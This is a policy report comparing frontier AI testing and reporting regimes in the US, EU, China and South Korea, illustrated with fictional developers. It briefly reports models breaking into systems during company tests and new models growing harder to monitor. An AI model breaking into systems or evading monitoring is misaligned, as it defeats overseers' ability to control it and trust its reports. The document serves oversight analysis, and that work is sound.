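BIS announced the rule on 9 September 2024 to turn its one-off survey into regular reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls that survey a pilot. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

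If Larkfield were planning a large training run, it would have to do the following:

1. By 15 April, it would email BIS a list of the runs and clusters it planned up to 15 October. Further notifications would fall due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.
2. BIS would send detailed questions, and Larkfield would have 30 days to answer them.
3. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
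4. If it had no more runs or clusters to report, it would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

The government might not hear about a fast project until after the model is released. Suppose Larkfield decided on 20 April to begin a 29-day run on 1 May. It could finish training by the end of May, release the model in June and first tell BIS on 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the test results might not arrive until 14 August. A six-month planning horizon gives early warning only if companies plan that far ahead and keep to their plans.

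The rule also weakened the connection to NIST. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) pointed out that the binding text mentioned neither NIST's guidance nor the four subjects in the interim rule. The text required answers about "relevant AI red-team testing" without defining what was relevant. BIS mentioned the four subjects when explaining the rule, and could have asked about them in its questionnaire. But BIS could then have changed which tests mattered by revising the questionnaire, without changing the rule.

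METR wanted BIS to restore both references. It also spotted a problem with the phrase "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", which BIS had taken from the order. In a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, a higher score may mean the model is more dangerous. METR proposed "improve safety" instead.

### What commenters wanted changed

Trade associations mainly objected to the work involved. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 for each of 15 companies, which is about 83 hours per quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said this was too low, because a report would need staff from computing, model development, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum per company, but the same total split among only five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

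The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), was willing to accept reports every six months, with 60 days to answer questions, and asked BIS to consult openly on the questionnaire. Open consultation was important because the rule left the choice of tests to the questionnaire. But longer intervals would have made it easier to train and release a model between reports.

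SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also objected on technical grounds that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage and that benchmarks were imperfect measures that companies could game. SIIA wanted open-ended questions that BIS could refine over time. Its comments suggest that the January survey had included questions about pausing development and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA thought that evaluators provided valuable evidence but usually couldn't decide whether a model was fit for release.

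In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Hamza Chaudhry (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed fixed categories for reporting each test's method, scenarios, inputs, outputs, errors, excluded data and limitations. Companies would also submit raw data and anonymous profiles of the testers, including their experience and any conflicts of interest. Open-ended questions would let companies explain unusual tests, but the answers would be hard to compare.

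Chaudhry requested raw data because averages can hide rare but important results. A model that gives useless advice in 98 of 100 conversations and a workable weapons procedure in the other two will look harmless on average. But sending the procedure to the government would create a dangerous file, and BIS planned to receive notifications by email. METR and SIIA both wanted better protection, and METR recommended end-to-end encryption.

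Other proposals aimed to fill the gaps between quarterly reports. Chaudhry would have given companies one week to report unexpected dangerous abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested special reports for major surprises and a schedule based on the usual length of large training runs. Chaudhry and IAPS also wanted employees to have a way to report directly to the government, because employees might know about a test that their company had left out. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* would have let third parties report as well.

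METR listed tests that BIS could ask about, including uplift trials, time horizons and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It expected later tests to add to or replace them. The list also included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped recommending in February 2026 because of contamination. If BIS had written the list into the rule, the rule would have needed an amendment within 18 months.

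### What happened after the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try something similar.

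AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, listed the proposed rule as still unfinished in November 2024. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. NIST's guidance, AI 800-1, remained only as a voluntary draft after the order ended.

### Starting before the standard is ready

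It was reasonable to start the reporting duty before the guidance was ready. If Commerce had waited for a final version of AI 800-1, it would have collected no test results under the order. The interim rule let it request them nearly a year before Trump revoked the order. He could have revoked it just as easily if the standard had been finished, but an act of Congress would have been harder to undo.

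The interim rule was still badly designed. It should have required companies to say, for each of the four subjects, whether they had tested the model and, if not, why not. Larkfield's competitor would then have had to admit that it had never tested whether its model could help someone with biological weapons. Commerce could also have asked for the basic test settings without waiting for NIST to agree on the best tests.

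A deadline would also have helped. The order could have made NIST's latest draft the temporary format for reports if no final guidance existed after, say, a year. Companies could have reported which parts of the draft they followed without having to follow all of it, since they could fairly object to following a draft that NIST might still correct.

A temporary arrangement like this suits a report, which a company can correct or add to later. It is much less suitable for a pass mark, because an untested method could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported the rule but acknowledged that even a good report doesn't guarantee that the company will act responsibly. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer could have reported an alarming result and released the model the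 same day.

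## Reporting duties in force in the European Union, China and South Korea

The reporting duties in the European Union, China and South Korea are still in force, unlike the one in Executive Order 14110. The EU lets developers follow a code of practice until there are formal standards for testing. China has a national standard with exact pass rates, and South Korea requires developers to submit the results of their own risk management.

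### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest this. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Executive Order 14110. A model with one trillion parameters reaches it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

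*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must include adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming, and document it. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

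Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluations to use protocols that are standardised and reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a protocol or set a pass mark. Meeting both requirements is hard because a protocol that many testers have agreed on is seldom the newest. A developer could use the guide that the International Network published in July 2026, but it doesn't cover the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires.

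### A code in place of a standard

Under the AI Act, *harmonised standards* are meant to fill this gap eventually. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard appears to cover the testing of general-purpose models. Until one does, developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, or show the Commission that another method is adequate.

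Standards for other parts of the Act are also late. Their absence was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so those rules will apply even if the standards are still missing. Legislators did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

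The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Signing is optional, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier to contest, or state that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

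### What the AI Office receives

A company that signs the chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, which is the Code's version of a frontier safety framework. It has to contain:

- the points at which the company will run quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training
- the risk tiers it uses, the reasons for them, and the safeguards it would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached
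- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model
- who is responsible for each part of the work, and how the company will update the document.

Under the Code, the fictitious developer Larkfield would have to justify to the AI Office its threshold of 25 successful break-ins. If it later raised the threshold to 35, it would have to record how and why in a changelog. This record would make a change made for convenience easier to notice, but Larkfield would still choose the threshold.

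The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If Larkfield notified the Commission on 1 March and planned a release on 1 April, the two deadlines would be 29 March and 18 March, so it would have to confirm the framework by 18 March.

Before release, Larkfield would also carry out a full risk assessment. It would identify the systemic risks, analyse each one with tests and other evidence, and decide whether the risks were acceptable. If they weren't, it would add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Under the Code, these tests should draw out the model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could. The quick tests during development don't have to meet that standard.

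The results go into a *Model Report*, which applies the framework to one model. The report describes the model, gives the results of its evaluations and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators, or the company's reasons for not using any. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, has sections on what to put in Model Reports and when to update them.

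The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. It can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The company doesn't have to wait for approval before selling the model, so if the AI Office disagrees with Larkfield's reasoning, it will probably say so after customers have Heron.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

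*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself rather than rely on what the company reports. The Office can do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

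*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), dated 20 July, describes the access that the Commission can demand. This may include the source code, the model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer can't leave restrictions in place that would seriously hinder the evaluation. These restrictions could well include refusal training and filters. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see the evaluators' questions.

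The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It checks for shared owners, managers or staff, and for contracts between the expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many experienced evaluators have worked for the large AI companies, so this check may rule out some of the best-qualified people.

The Commission has a legal right to access models, but it doesn't appear to have announced any evaluations by early December 2026. Britain's AISI has plenty of testing experience but no such right. Access to model weights is of little use without staff who can test them well. The Code's chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and recruiting as actively as AISI does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

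### Fines and other penalties

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, compared with $10,000 in the American rule of 2024.

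The Act punishes breaches of its duties, and a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities isn't a breach. Larkfield could report that Heron succeeded at 31 break-ins and still comply, provided it had tested the model properly and reduced the risk. It could be fined if it had skipped the test, misled the AI Office or refused access to the model.

The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" the model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent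 risk of serious damage.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. The emergency measure could matter more than the fine for a model that the company may replace within months.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

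Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the European Commission. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they included some of the most advanced developers.

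Euronews linked the safety requests to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Virkkunen's later account suggests that the August questions covered more than the break-ins. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions specifically about those incidents.

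She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's new questions cover how many incidents there were and which took place in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

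Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason is presumably that they happened during the companies' own tests, in one case with an unreleased model, whereas the Act mainly governs models on the EU market. The Commission could respond that the Code's signatories promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

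Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, but Article 55 doesn't mention them. The AI Office derives the requirement from the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code states it explicitly. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that good internal tests are enough.

### China's filing procedure

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, require providers to complete a filing before opening a service to the public if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The provider assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and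 can test the service itself before the national regulator decides. A company that builds on a model that has already completed filing usually goes through a simpler registration.

The Interim Measures are short and general. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of China's technical requirements as a supporting document that made the Measures specific enough to apply. The current version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, was issued in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a provider that ignores it will find it harder to persuade the regulator during the filing procedure that its service is safe.

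CESI, a state standards institute, drafted the standard with universities, government bodies and many of the companies that must use it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. It applies to providers, but regulators and outside assessors can use it too.

### The question banks and pass rates

State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

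- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, or spreading pornography or false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex and age
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy
- two risks, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

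The provider writes its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the rest. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. The provider also needs one bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of questions that it should answer.

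| What the provider checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
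| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank of questions keeps a provider from passing simply by making its model refuse anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. The model must answer nearly all of them, and answers containing prohibited content count against it in the main test.

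The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's own answers, before any filter removes bad ones. Providers also need such protections, but can't use them to meet the rule.

### One service goes through the test

Suppose that Qingtan, a fictitious company in Hangzhou, wants to open a chatbot to the public.

1. It plans to train the model on posts from an online forum and checks a random sample of 500. Prohibited content appears in 35 of them, or 7 per cent. The limit is 5 per cent, so Qingtan can't use the forum.
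2. Staff read 4,000 items from the remaining training text and find 3,884 acceptable, or 97.1 per cent. Software checks a tenth of the text and accepts 98.6 per cent. Both results pass.
3. Qingtan writes the three question banks. Staff judge the model's answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank and accept 921. Software judges another 1,000 answers and accepts 934. Both are above the minimum of 900.
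4. The model refuses 289 of 300 questions that it should refuse, which passes. But it also refuses 21 of 300 that it should answer, including several about an emperor. It may refuse no more than 15, so it fails.
5. Qingtan retrains the model to be less cautious and repeats the tests. The model now refuses 12 of the questions it should answer. It also refuses only 286 of the forbidden ones, one more than the minimum. Its scores on the main bank stay above 900.
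6. Qingtan checks the rest of the standard's requirements, such as its complaints channel and its protections for children, and files the results with the provincial office.

The standard treats 286 refusals in a sample of 300 as a clear pass, but a model with a true refusal rate of 94 per cent, which is too low, would still pass by chance more than a quarter of the time. The main test is more precise because its samples are larger. A model whose answers each had an 89 per cent chance of being acceptable would pass a check of 1,000 answers about 17 per cent of the time. The standard doesn't require confidence intervals or limit how often a provider can repeat a test.

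A bigger problem is that averaging across so many risks can hide complete failure on one of them. If the main bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 50 and lose just 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, 20 of the 500 questions might concern terrorism, so a model that answered all 20 could still refuse 96 per cent overall and pass. A separate pass rate for each of the most serious risks would prevent this, although the provider would need more questions to measure each rate reliably.

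### What the Chinese standard leaves out

The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of human control over a model, or help with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons. A provider could include a question about making a pathogen under the headings of terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require it to. By contrast, the Commission's list of large-scale harms for the most advanced models includes all of these dangers, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

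The Chinese test also uses a different method, assessing the model's answers to questions rather than what it can do on a simulated network. A model capable of taking over a company network would pass if it refused to discuss the subject, and might pass even if it did discuss it.

TC260, the committee responsible for the Chinese standard, discusses the dangers of weapons and loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. But the framework is guidance without pass rates, and a company can complete its filing without having tested for either danger.

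### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

Article 32 of the Korean act covers systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree. Cooley (2026) puts the threshold at a cumulative 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The act refers to the total used in training, although Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the figure as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. A draft notice described by Baker Botts added criteria based on risk, so a large model might not be covered if it posed little danger.

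The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't specify a question bank or a pass rate, so a developer could send the ministry much of what it has already written for the EU.

Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, who also handles these submissions. The rule applies, for example, to companies with at least one million average daily users in the country, according to the US International Trade Administration. The ministry expected OpenAI and Google to need a representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

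The penalties are mild. The ministry can order a company that doesn't comply to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry planned to defer these fines for at least a year, but *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. A revised decree approved in July 2026 covered matters such as public procurement and support for startups, and *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (MLex, 2026) mentions no change to the safety threshold.

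### The same model under three laws

| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The developer, following the Code or another adequate method | The provider writes the questions; the national standard sets the risks, sample sizes and pass rates | The developer |
| Who runs it? | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own | The provider or an outside assessor; the regulator can test the service too | The developer |
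| Who sees the result? | The AI Office | The CAC and its provincial office | The science ministry |
| What can failure lead to? | Orders to reduce the risk, a fine, or a ban or recall in extreme cases | The service may not open to the public | An order to correct the problem, then a small fine if the company ignores it |

Suppose that Heron took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In the EU, Larkfield would have to test it for systemic risk and use its Model Report to explain the 31 successful break-ins. Larkfield would have no such duty in South Korea, because Heron is below the threshold there. If Larkfield wanted to offer a Heron chatbot to the Chinese public, neither the training compute nor the break-ins would matter, but the chatbot would have to answer questions about Chinese history without saying anything prohibited.

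Larkfield can also predict the Chinese result much more easily than the European one, because it can count its acceptable answers before it files. In the EU, it has to guess whether officials will find its reasoning convincing. This predictability is useful to a company, but China achieves it by measuring something simpler.

None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish full test results, so the public sees much less than the government does and depends on what companies choose to release.

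### Can the EU check what companies tell it?

The main criticism of the EU's approach is that the EU trusts developers too much. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. A company that understated its compute might never come under the rules, and one that made little effort to draw out its model's capabilities during testing could truthfully report a reassuring score.

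The Commission can answer that it has the power to check and is preparing to use it. It can demand a model's weights, and outside evaluators give it evidence that the company didn't produce alone. The AI Office is developing a system to score these evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. The system could make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly, inexperienced assessor.

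The AI Office has also invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to that of a company's staff. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks how much these evaluators should see, what they could publish, and on what grounds a company could delay publication.

This answer is good in principle, but so far the AI Office has only requested information. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. This order is reasonable because Article 92 lets the office test for compliance only after the information it has requested proves insufficient, although it can investigate systemic risks without waiting for that. The Commission would learn how far it could trust the reports it receives by competently evaluating just one frontier model, and every other developer would then have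 a reason to be careful with theirs.

### Is the Chinese standard a safety test?

Critics of the Chinese approach can say that it mainly tests whether a chatbot is politically acceptable, and that the company being tested writes the questions. The first group of risks includes both content that most countries would want to limit, such as the promotion of terrorism, and criticism of the state that would be legal elsewhere. A pass therefore gives other governments very little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

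The standard's focus on everyday harms rather than catastrophic risk is defensible, because it covers services for the general public, and ordinary users are far more likely to meet insults, false information and breaches of privacy than a bioweapon. Fixed sample sizes and pass rates also treat companies alike, and the regulator can run its own questions if it doubts a provider's. But none of this justifies the lack of a comparable test for weapons or cyberattacks for China's most capable models, particularly when people abroad can download many of them.

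In its introduction to an English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET also says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The filing procedure partly addresses this concern, because a company that needs permission to launch has a strong reason to prepare its tests carefully, but the company has less reason to repeat them with the same care for each update. The standard calls for a new assessment after every important update, but the provider carries it out itself and largely decides which updates are important.

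## US state laws and federal bills on testing and reporting

Since Executive Order 14110 ended, no federal law in the United States has required developers to test frontier models or report the results. California, New York and Illinois have partly filled the gap with laws that require the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Several bills in Congress would add outside testing by private assessors, the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Department of Energy, but none had become law by early December 2026.

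### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and test for capability thresholds, use outside assessors, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

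When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

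SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't specify a test or standard. For example, the fictitious developer Larkfield could write that it records the model version and number of runs, as NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends, and leave out the draft's advice on reporting uncertainty, and readers would have to notice the omission themselves.

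New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds annual outside audits from 2028. Both laws also leave developers to explain how they use standards. The state laws are similar enough that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with them as a group. It found that the draft's rules on frameworks, including a yearly review and a 30-day deadline for publishing important changes, "closely track the state laws".

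Illinois's audits should make the frameworks harder to ignore. If Larkfield promised to give each model ten attempts at every practice break-in but gave it only one, an auditor could find out. But as under the White House accord, the auditor would have no common threshold to apply.

California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but sets no qualifications for them, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak assessor.

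### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July.

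The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. Section 6 makes the duties cumulative, so a company in the top tier has the duties of all three.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
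| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | A public framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation |

The bill counts spending, so it would cover a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little. SB 53's main duties would apply to that company only once its revenue passed $500 million.

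Section 4 resembles the state laws, with some additions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the government could reject one that was too vague. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, and the company couldn't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The section calls for companies to incorporate widely accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", but doesn't mention NIST or any particular standard.

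Under Section 5, an independent verification organisation seeking a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it proposed to use and explaining how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if the methods became obsolete. These requirements are a sensible way to deal with tests that become too easy.

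It also means two licensed assessors could use different tests. Larkfield's assessor might count the practice break-ins a model completes, while the assessor for its rival, Pellworth, might use a simulated network, and nobody could compare the results. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments, for example by making every assessor report the token budget, number of runs and uncertainty in the same way.

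The assessor must decide whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment is broader than any benchmark. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that costs $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If customers gain $2 billion a year from the model, its developer could argue that it needs no more safeguards. An assessor could reply that a disaster deserves more weight than its expected loss. The bill requires assessors to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't specify how, so two careful assessors might disagree even after running the same tests.

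The company would choose and pay its assessor, but the bill has protections against leniency. Assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. However, the bill would shield licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

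*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, called the July text "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

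Government test methods could matter most here. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, the Secretary must use them in a technical assessment before making the finding that supports a final order. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so its guidance might well count as published methods. A provisional order does not require the assessment, which is reasonable in an emergency.

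The system would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027, and companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. If the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor on 1 December 2027, the very large companies would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

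### Bills that make the government the tester

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete this review and could extend it by another 30.

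MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill leaves the detailed definition of covered models to regulations that the Commerce Department would write in coordination with the NSA and others.

This default protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that a staff shortage would leave models unreviewed even though review is compulsory. If four developers each submitted a model every two months, the NSA would have 24 reviews a year, with about two under way at any time, or four if it always took the extension. That seems manageable for an agency of its size, but reviews of substantially modified models would add to the total.

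An older bill would assign testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme of "standardized and classified testing", with red teams as skilled as serious attackers. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

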